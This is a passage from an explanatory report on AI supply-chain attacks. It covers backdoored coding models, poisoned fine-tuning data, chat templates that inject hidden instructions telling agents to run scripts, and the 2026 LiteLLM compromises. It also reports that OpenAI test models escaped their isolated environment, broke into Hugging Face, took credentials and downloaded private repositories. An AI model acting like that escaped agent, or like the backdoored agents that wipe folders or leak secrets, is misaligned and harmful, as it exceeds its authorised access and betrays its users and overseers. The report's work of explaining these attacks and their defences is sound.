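In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker has much more control. Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a good open model and publishes it as an improved coding model. They used models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough for a developer to run locally. A keyword in something the agent reads while working, such as a file, triggered the backdoor. The payloads wiped the project folder, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the machine to remote control.

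The training set began with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. The researchers added poisoned examples, each paired with a clean copy of the same task that lacked the trigger. Without those copies, a model may learn to respond to the context around the trigger instead of the trigger itself. The researchers define the poisoning rate as a share of the original clean tasks, so a rate of 50% means adding 1,200 poisoned examples and 1,200 clean copies. The poisoned examples then make up a quarter of the final 4,800.

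They then tested the agents on five well-known open-source projects that had not appeared in the training data. The attack never worked at poisoning rates of 10% or less. At 25% it worked between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the model and payload, and at 50% it worked between 84% and 95% of the time. On tasks like those in the training set, it worked at least 86% of the time at a poisoning rate of 25%.

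This helps explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 traces. They tested their agents on new tasks, but in the same simulated shop with the same tools. A backdoor that has to work in an unfamiliar project needs more poisoned traces, at least with the methods in these two studies. Syros and colleagues also used newer models that write out their reasoning before they act.

In the poisoned examples, the model wrote that it had noticed the trigger and would now carry out the payload. When the researchers removed those sentences, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. A person who read the agent's reasoning would have a good chance of catching this version of the attack. But Syros and colleagues cite other researchers who trained models to give an attacker's output while writing innocent-looking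 reasoning, so reading the reasoning may not catch later versions.

The backdoor training made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers used a short round of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. This barely changed the attack success rate on unfamiliar projects, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% after the backdoor training and recovered to 40.9%. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and ended at 47.3%. *Kerkoporta* says the models recovered most or all of the loss, but the larger model recovered none of it on this benchmark. Much of the remaining gap came from tasks that ran out of time, so a user might notice that the agent is slow before noticing anything else wrong with it.

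The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in coding software that was not used in the training. The researchers built the poisoned examples with Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. Success rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source coding agent, and to 37% and 63% in Codex, which has the model write commands in a different form.

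Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

An attacker can also put a backdoor into a model by editing its weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus that edits fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the method needs no retraining and makes an agent execute the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Someone who had broken into an inference provider and could write to its stored model files might prefer this to assembling thousands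 of training examples. An edit made at that stage changes the file's hash, so comparing it with the developer's published hash would expose the edit. Microsoft also found that strong AI agents can spot the unusual weights.

### Triggers with no secret phrase

A trigger can be a tool the model has access to, as well as a phrase that someone types. Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to misbehave whenever it had a tool for running commands. On the first turn of a conversation, the model used the tool once to send out a secret from the machine it was running on. It then answered the user normally and did not mention the command.

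The researchers varied the standing instructions in the training examples, and left them out of some, so that no particular wording could become the trigger. The finished model misbehaved in all five tool-call formats used in training and did nothing when no command tool was available. It also misbehaved in all 20 trials where the standing instructions prohibited the behavior. The training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max, a chip found in laptops.

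A company that tried this model in an ordinary chat window would see nothing wrong, because the trigger is present only when the company connects the model to its tools. But the model misbehaves in every conversation where it can run commands, so one test with a command tool and a log of the commands it ran would reveal the problem. A rarer trigger reaches fewer victims but is harder to find by chance.

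Syros and colleagues made a more selective version. Their model misbehaved only if the keyword appeared and Claude Code offered a particular tool. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded 63% of the time for the smaller model and 95% for the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in different coding software. An attacker could use this to target the users of one product. Syros and colleagues also describe a backdoor by other researchers that depends on the length of the input. Haryati and Zychlinski cite one that becomes active when the system date reaches a chosen year and then works on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

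Testing for suspicious words would miss all of these. The practical worry for Larkfield is a condition that arises in its own work, such as a client's name or the presence of an email tool.

### An attack split between two files

Some attacks look like a backdoor even though nobody has changed the model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) split an attack between a wrapper script, which prepares prompts and cleans up answers, and a settings file that the script reads.

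The script contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two cryptographic fingerprints. When the application runs, the script uses a secret key to calculate a fingerprint of the marker, then calculates another of its own code. The script changes the model's finished answer, for instance by adding text, only if both fingerprints match the values in the settings file. The method needs no access to the model because the script acts only on the finished answer. Arif and colleagues tried it on 15 models, including closed commercial ones.

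Simpler versions, with a readable condition in only one of the files, also worked but were easy to find. In the split version, neither file contains a readable trigger. A reviewer who read the script line by line would still find code that changes answers under some condition, even without knowing the condition.

The attack requires a secret key that is in neither file. The attacker has to get the key into the victim's system when the application runs, for example through a deployment setting. An outsider who only publishes the two files cannot do that, so the method suits someone who also has access to the deployment, such as a contractor or an intruder who can change settings.

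### What each attacker needs

The success rates above cannot be compared, because the studies used different models, tasks and ways of counting successes. The access each attack requires is a better guide to who could carry it out.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 250-document study | About 250 documents in the training text | A developer pretrains a model on them |
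| Hu and colleagues | Up to 0.1% of the training text | A developer pretrains a model and turns it into an agent |
| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned data | A few hundred fine-tuning examples | A developer fine-tunes an agent on them |
| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned environment | A website or tool that a teacher model uses | The teacher obeys, and a developer trains on its traces |
| Syros and colleagues | The whole fine-tuning process | Someone downloads the model and gives it tools |
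| Haryati and Zychlinski | The whole fine-tuning process | Someone downloads the model and lets it run commands |
| Microsoft, Lazarus | A copy of the weights | Someone runs the edited copy |
| Arif and colleagues | A script, a settings file and a secret key at run time | Someone deploys both files |

The attacks that need the least access also give the attacker the least control. A person who posts documents on the web cannot choose which developer collects them or check whether the model learned the backdoor. A person who fine-tunes and publishes a model can test it thoroughly first, but then has to persuade people to download an unfamiliar model. Larkfield neither trains nor downloads models, so it is exposed to these attacks only through its vendors' choices.

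An intruder with write access to a well-known vendor's training data would avoid both problems, because they could poison a product that already has customers. None of these studies tested such an attack, and the intruder would first have to get past the vendor's security controls. The experiments suggest that poisoning the model would then be comparatively easy.

### Backdoors in commercial models

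Researchers built all these weight backdoors themselves, and none of the studies describes one that an attacker had planted in a model a company was using. 송 (2026) reported on a South Korean news site, in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, that no real abuse of Lazarus had been observed. Attackers have put malicious scripts into model files on public sites, but those scripts run when a program loads the file and do not depend on what the model has learned.

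The lack of a known case is hard to interpret. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems in general, argues that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, since victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to advertise. Weight backdoors are also unusually easy to miss, because the model works normally in ordinary tests. But most criminals may have had no need to train a model, since stolen credentials and malicious scripts already give them a quicker way in and they can see at once whether it has worked. The experiments are good evidence that weight backdoors are possible in small models, but they provide no estimate of how many commercial models contain one.

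## How can a downloaded model file carry an attack?

A model download contains more than weights, and attackers have hidden harmful code or instructions in several of the other parts. Companies that run open models on their own machines use these downloads, and the inference provider behind Larkfield's assistant may use them too.

### What comes with the weights

Developers usually publish a model on Hugging Face as a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. The weights take up nearly all the space. A configuration file specifies the model's size and layout and which code the loading software should use. Tokenizer files contain the rules for splitting text into tokens and often the chat template. If the model has an unusual design, the repository may also include Python code that the loading software has to run.

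The weights file can run code if it uses an older format called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects that a Python program saved, and those instructions can start other programs. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when someone loaded them. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was disguised as a language model but contained no weights. It connected the victim's computer to a server from which the attacker could send commands. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and the site's scanners had either found no issue or not finished checking it.

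The newer safetensors format stores only a model's weights and a table of their names, shapes and positions, so the file contains no instructions to run. The format doesn't protect the configuration, the chat template or any Python code, which sit in separate files in the repository. The weights can also still contain a backdoor that an attacker trained into them.

Hugging Face's loading software has a setting, trust_remote_code, that is supposed to keep a repository's own code from running unless the user allows it. Researchers have found several ways around it. Pluto Security found that changing one field in a configuration file could make Transformers, the company's main library for loading models, run an attacker's code. The flaw affected versions released over about six months, until March 2026, if a certain add-on was installed. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw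 ran attacker code* (2026) notes that even organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance were affected.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported related flaws in Diffusers, another of the company's libraries. Diffusers checked the configuration in one request and fetched the model in another. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get code past the check. Hugging Face fixed this on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

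### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 for the security project malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

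A chat template formats a conversation, but it can also add text that the user does not see in the chat window. Programs that run GGUF models usually process the template in a restricted environment where it cannot start other software. These attacks got around the restriction by making the model produce the harmful command, which a person or an agent would then run.

The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything there, so the models worked normally. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it does not allow leftover data. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

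The chat templates in the two models were harmless until 26 November, so inspecting them before then would not have revealed the attack. That day, the attacker replaced them with versions that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Running that command in Windows' command tool would extract the program hidden in the model file and start it.

The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. If an inference provider served one of these models with its template intact, the false instruction could affect the agents of every customer who used the model.

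Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but according to the report, Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. Downloading or loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. The Mir2k models infected a computer only if someone ran the printed command on Windows. The timdedid attack worked only if the agent using the model could run commands and the model followed the added instruction.

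| Account | Models | Downloads | What had to happen after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user ran a command that the model printed |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with access to a command tool obeyed the hidden instruction |

Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but nothing to start it. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

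Düzgün's scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. This is not the rate of malicious models on the site, because Düzgün searched for malicious templates and hidden data, a search that would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. The scan also missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one malicious file was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models, and its page showed 173 downloads.

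Pillar Security had already demonstrated a poisoned template in July 2025, according to Düzgün, who also cites later laboratory work that tested the method on 18 models.

### Program code that comes with a model

Companies sometimes fine-tune a downloaded model on their own machines to keep private data away from vendors. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) showed that local fine-tuning does not protect the data if the model comes with malicious code. The attack works even when the training machine has no internet connection.

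Suppose Larkfield's workspace vendor downloads a model with its Python code and fine-tunes it on old support emails, some of which contain passwords. The code scans the training data for text that looks like a secret. It numbers each secret it finds and adds a hidden training example that teaches the model to answer that number with the secret. After the vendor puts the finished model into its product, the attacker opens an ordinary account, enters each number in turn and receives the secrets. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up.

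Li and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using three kinds of training data in which they had planted artificial secrets. They counted a success only if both the secret and its check code were exactly right.

| Training data | Secrets recovered | Loss of ordinary performance, relative to clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 98.38% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 100% | 2.4% |
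| Email summaries | 99.08% | 2.9% |

An earlier method that relied on poisoned weights recovered none of the secrets. That method works only if a secret follows a particular phrase, whereas the malicious code can detect one anywhere in the data. The artificial secrets might have been easier to find than real ones, so the researchers also tested the search step on real emails from the energy company Enron. The search step found 98.88% of the sensitive passages, but about one in six of the passages it flagged was not sensitive.

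The attack has limited capacity. Secrets made up about 0.37% of the training text in the main tests, and when that share rose to 0.68%, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker also has to write the search rules in advance and be able to query the finished model, so a company that keeps its model strictly internal is much less exposed.

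The vendor would see few signs that anything was wrong. The code kept its extra training out of the error figure that engineers watch, though training took 13.8% longer. Four code scanners raised no alerts. Li and colleagues also had two AI models audit the code, and neither identified the theft in a total of 30 audits. The researchers concede that a specialist who traced how data moved through the code might find it.

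Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example, stopped the attack completely. But it also removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning, and malicious code could switch it off. The more direct defence is to refuse to run code from a model's repository. This would rule out nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models that Li and colleagues surveyed on Hugging Face, because they require such code.

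Real attackers have used a simpler version. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of a fake Llama model published on 24 November. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that collected credentials from the computer loading it and uploaded them to the attacker's repository. An AI agent had built the model, and the first test run published the agent's own keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, two days before Düzgün's scan, so none of them is among the five. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

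### Abandoned and copied names

Software can also download the wrong model because it requests models by name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, published in 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an attacker can exploit the trust people place in a name.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name followed by its model name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that anyone could register an account name after its owner deleted the account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old model name, and any program that still requested that model would download the attacker's version. SecurityWeek adds that models were also at risk if their owners had moved them to a new account name.

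Researchers at Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from outside developers. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the researchers gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure, and thousands of open-source projects contained references that an attacker could exploit.

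One defence is to request a specific commit, the identifier of one recorded version of a repository. A replacement uploaded by a new owner would have a different commit, so the download would fail. Anyone who had requested an earlier version this way would have avoided the Mir2k templates of 26 November, but would still have received the hidden program. A company can also keep its own copy of a model it has checked.

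Attackers can copy a repository's name more easily than they can take it over. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. A script in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated that number to make the model look popular, which is another reason not to treat download counts as victim counts.

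### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker with access to Hugging Face's systems might be able to change a genuine model without changing its name. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into those systems. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models escaped it and searched Hugging Face for material that would help with the test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's servers process the datasets that users upload, and a malicious dataset made one server run the attacker's code. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run code on 41 of these dataset workers between 11 and 13 July. The agents also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

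Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. OpenAI's technical report, which gives much more detail about the intrusion, does not mention any change to a hosted model.

The agents published new malicious datasets and used a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken, but OpenAI does not describe any agent altering the examples in a dataset that other people train on. In another case, an agent modified a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change for inclusion. The proposal was closed, and the change never reached a released product.

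The agents could have done more, because they had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Dubach likewise points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders may have had the access to change software packages, even though no unauthorised package went out.

### Working credentials in public datasets

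Many more credentials were exposed than those 14. Ayrey (2026) reported in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* that the security company Truffle Security had searched every public dataset on the site and found 221,303 different working credentials across 6,003 datasets.

Some could change software or models that other people download:

| What the credential allowed | Number found |
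|---|---|
| Upload software images to Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run applications | 318 |
| Write to Hugging Face repositories | 237 |
| Change code in GitHub repositories | 223 |
| Publish packages through GitHub | 110 |

One credential may appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers could count it more than once. Truffle Security found no working credentials for npm or PyPI, the main public package sites for JavaScript and Python.

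Someone who found one of the Hugging Face credentials could replace a model in its real repository without having to imitate its name. Ayrey does not report that anyone had done so. Many of the other credentials looked much less valuable. For example, judging by the names, most of the 8,594 working database logins seemed to be for tutorials and hobby projects.

Credentials can reach these datasets indirectly. Someone pasted code into a chatbot, and the code contained a working Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of a public research dataset, which other users copied about 18 times. Deleting the original would leave the key in the copies, so the company would have to cancel the key.

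## How do attackers use the software that connects companies to models?

A stolen key like the lending company's usually opens one account. Attackers can get many keys at once from a gateway, because it needs a working key for every provider it uses.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Model providers use different request formats, and each issues its own keys and sends its own bill. If Larkfield's workspace vendor used five providers without a gateway, its engineers would have to write code for all five formats and give provider keys to every program that calls a model. A gateway lets every program send its requests to one place in one format. It picks a provider, converts the request, attaches that provider's key and records the cost.

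According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026), the open-source gateway LiteLLM lets programs reach more than 100 models through a single format, OpenAI's. Programmers can build it into their software as a library or run it as a server that a whole company shares. The server keeps the provider keys in a database. An attacker who gets into that server can therefore take the keys to all the model accounts behind it, as 박 (2026) explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

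Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. An attack on LiteLLM could therefore spread widely, but the figure doesn't measure how many organisations attackers have reached.

An attacker who has only stolen keys can run models at the company's expense, but one who controls the gateway can also read requests and change answers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws that let a user with few privileges become the administrator of a LiteLLM server and then run code on it. The researchers were looking for a way to control an agent without tricking the model.

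In March and October 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM's own releases, which companies then installed, so the attackers did not have to break into gateways one at a time.

### The March attack began in a security scanner

Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically whenever their code changes. On 19 March, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with two add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub, the site where LiteLLM and many other projects keep their source code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one add-on and all seven on the other. Projects that requested a version by one of these labels then received the attackers' code.

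The code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials. Build machines often hold powerful credentials because they need permission to publish finished software. The attackers, a group researchers call TeamPCP, used the stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of other projects, which stole more credentials. By 23 March they had put malicious code into dozens of JavaScript packages and into tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

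LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automated checks. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token that could publish LiteLLM packages on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release process. They left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The two LiteLLM versions contained the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers put it in the file that runs the gateway server. In 1.82.8, they added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware also ran when someone used an unrelated Python program.

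Sources differ on what triggered the malware in litellm 1.82.7. The official advisory, which Schaumann reproduces in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), says that loading any part of the package started it, whereas Datadog's analysis ties it to the gateway server file. Datadog advises companies not to assume a machine is safe unless they can prove the malware never ran there.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied environment variables, settings where programs often keep the keys they use to access model providers. It encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

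Deleting the package did not end the attack, because the malware had installed a second program, disguised as a telemetry service, that regularly contacted the attackers' server for more code to run. On Kubernetes, a system for managing applications across many machines, the malware also tried to spread through the whole cluster. Datadog therefore recommends replacing every credential the infected machine could reach and rebuilding critical systems.

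Users who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, avoided the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image specifies the exact version of each package it needs, so it did not include the malicious releases. LiteLLM's own cloud service was also unaffected.

Other companies could have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because many AI packages install it automatically. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

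### How long the March versions were available

Sources differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's notice says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but warns that anyone who installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 may have the malware. CryptoSlate reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports that it blocked further downloads 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload by quarantining the packages, and that users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

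PyPI's figures are the best evidence because PyPI hosted the files and imposed the quarantine. If the upload took place at 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11. A company that checked its records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection.

PyPI also estimated from the downloads that 40% to 50% of installations automatically take the newest version. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so about 258,000 installations would be expected during the 152 minutes of the attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that number. The other installations were presumably set to use a particular earlier version.

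### Mercor and the number of victims

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data written by human experts, confirmed a breach linked to the March attack. Such a breach could expose customers' plans as well as Mercor's own data, since the work a developer orders can reveal what it is training its models to do. An intruder who could also change the training data could use the firm to carry out the poisoning attacks that Boisvert and colleagues tested, though the confirmed breach is not evidence that anyone did this.

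The larger numbers are estimates of exposure. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed.

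The archive is stronger evidence than a download count because it contains data that the attackers took. But a company's domain could appear there because of one login on an infected machine, which might belong to a supplier or a former employee. The archive therefore does not show that intruders entered the systems of 2,488 companies.

### The October attack began with an exposed key

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which uses a short-lived token for each release. This replaced the kind of token the attackers had used in March, which works until somebody cancels it. In October, an attacker took control of the new release process.

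*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file appeared in one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents propose code changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key. Overwriting the file could not remove any copies that outsiders had already made.

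LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token because the platform's agents needed access to GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted what it could do. On 10 October, 136 days after the key became public, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub did not ask for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, because tokens of this type are exempt from that check.

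The attacker used this access to run automated jobs that stole credentials, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker deleted the job records within minutes. The security company Socket still found evidence of the jobs (Zanki, 2026, *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*).

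On LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to model providers. LiteLLM thus suffered the same kind of theft as its users did 11 days later.

Some early reports give a different explanation. During the investigation, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a software flaw and found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway. Markovic and 박 repeat parts of that account, but Wang's later report replaces it.

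### How the attacker redirected the release

LiteLLM's release repository contained the instructions for building and publishing each version, including where to find the source code. The attacker tried to change that location to a lookalike repository whose account name differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen, but couldn't get the change past the release repository's strict approval rules. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off those rules and make the change.

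Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this safeguard to publish new versions and bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

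The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but restoring it would probably not have stopped this attacker because, as Wang points out, the owner's token could loosen or remove the rule. He believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens because two ordinary approvals would attract less attention in the logs. One stolen token could override the other safeguards, which was a more serious weakness than the relaxed rule.

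| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and redirects the release process |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
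| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images on Docker Hub |

The package was available on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes and the Docker Hub images for about 2 hours 33 minutes. The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them. Companies that used the official Docker image had been safe in March, but in October the image contained the malware, even under general labels such as "latest", which some companies use to get updates automatically. Only the private registry for LiteLLM's enterprise customers remained clean.

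### Why an official process can publish malicious code

An automated release process fetches source code from a set location, builds a package, signs it and uploads it. LiteLLM's process checked whether authorised accounts had started and approved the release, but it could not detect that an attacker had stolen them. Once the attacker had changed the source location, the remaining steps ran as designed and produced an official, signed release of the attacker's code.

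A malicious release can also have a valid provenance record, which is a signed statement of where, how and from what a file was built. PyPI recommends these records partly because they help users notice when a release has not come from a project's usual process. They would help against an attack like the one in March, when the attackers uploaded the packages themselves, but the malicious release in October came from the usual process.

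A record that identified only LiteLLM's release process would have looked normal. If it had also named the source code repository, the customer's software could have detected the extra hyphen, but only by comparing that name with the expected one.

Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code would also have revealed a difference. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the source bundle that accompanied the release with a public version of the code and found that all but five files matched. Four of the five had edits that also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth, which controls how the package is built, had one extra line that copied a folder of malware into the finished package.

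Because the attacker had left the malicious folder out of the source bundle, that line was the only visible sign of the attack in the bundle. An automated comparison could have flagged the line before installation, but it would also flag the harmless edits in ordinary LiteLLM releases, and someone would have to check each one.

### What the October release stole

Like version 1.82.8 in March, the October release ran its malware whenever Python started. Using pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, could set it off because pip is a Python program. A company that installed an older LiteLLM version to fix the problem could therefore run the malware again. 박 advises deleting the malicious files first.

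The malware collected browser passwords, cloud credentials and the login details for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. If it could reach a LiteLLM gateway's database, it also took the provider keys stored there. A separate program on Linux and Mac computers contacted the attacker every hour and could download and run new code.

If Larkfield's workspace vendor had installed this version on its gateway server, the attacker could have taken the vendor's provider keys and used the hourly connection to install code that changed the answers Larkfield's employees received. Accounts of the October attack describe credential theft and remote access, but none reports altered answers.

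Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also found that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals run models on such accounts at the owners' expense, which is called LLMjacking.

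The tests are good evidence that the malware stole working credentials from at least some users, but no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but 박 notes that the download count includes copies made by mirror sites and automated build systems.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
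| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker got in | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Uncancelled master key, then the owner's GitHub token |
| LiteLLM's release process | Bypassed | Redirected |
| Official public Docker images | Clean | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Publicly confirmed victims | Mercor, among others that may not have come forward | None by 26 October |

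Investigators have linked the March attack to TeamPCP, and Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to the group. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker. The two attacks hit the same project and started the malware in a similar way, but neither fact shows that the same people were responsible.

### The Miasma attack on AI coding tools

Developers also connect to models through AI coding tools, and attackers can reach those developers through the projects they open. In June 2026, attackers placed malicious code in Microsoft repositories in an attack known as Miasma. The code ran when a developer opened an affected project in an AI coding tool.

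Opening a project in a coding tool can be dangerous because many of these tools read settings from the project's folder, and some can run commands listed in those settings at startup. A developer who only wanted to look at the code could trigger such a command without installing a package or sending the model a request. Training the model to refuse harmful instructions would not help, because the tool can run the command before the model does anything.

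The presence of malicious code in Microsoft's repositories does not show how many developers opened the projects or lost credentials.

Reports also describe malicious packages related to Miasma that had valid provenance records. This is plausible because an attacker who controls a project's build process can obtain a genuine record for a malicious package, just as LiteLLM's attacker obtained a genuine signature. A company that accepts every package with a valid record would install the malicious package.

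## How does a breach at an AI tool reach its customers' accounts?

Many AI tools store tokens that give them access to their customers' email, files and sales records. Attackers who break into a tool's servers can sometimes use these tokens to steal that data without first getting malicious code onto the customers' machines, which the LiteLLM attackers had to do.

### What an OAuth grant gives the vendor

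Each Larkfield employee approved the assistant's OAuth grant for email once, in a few clicks:

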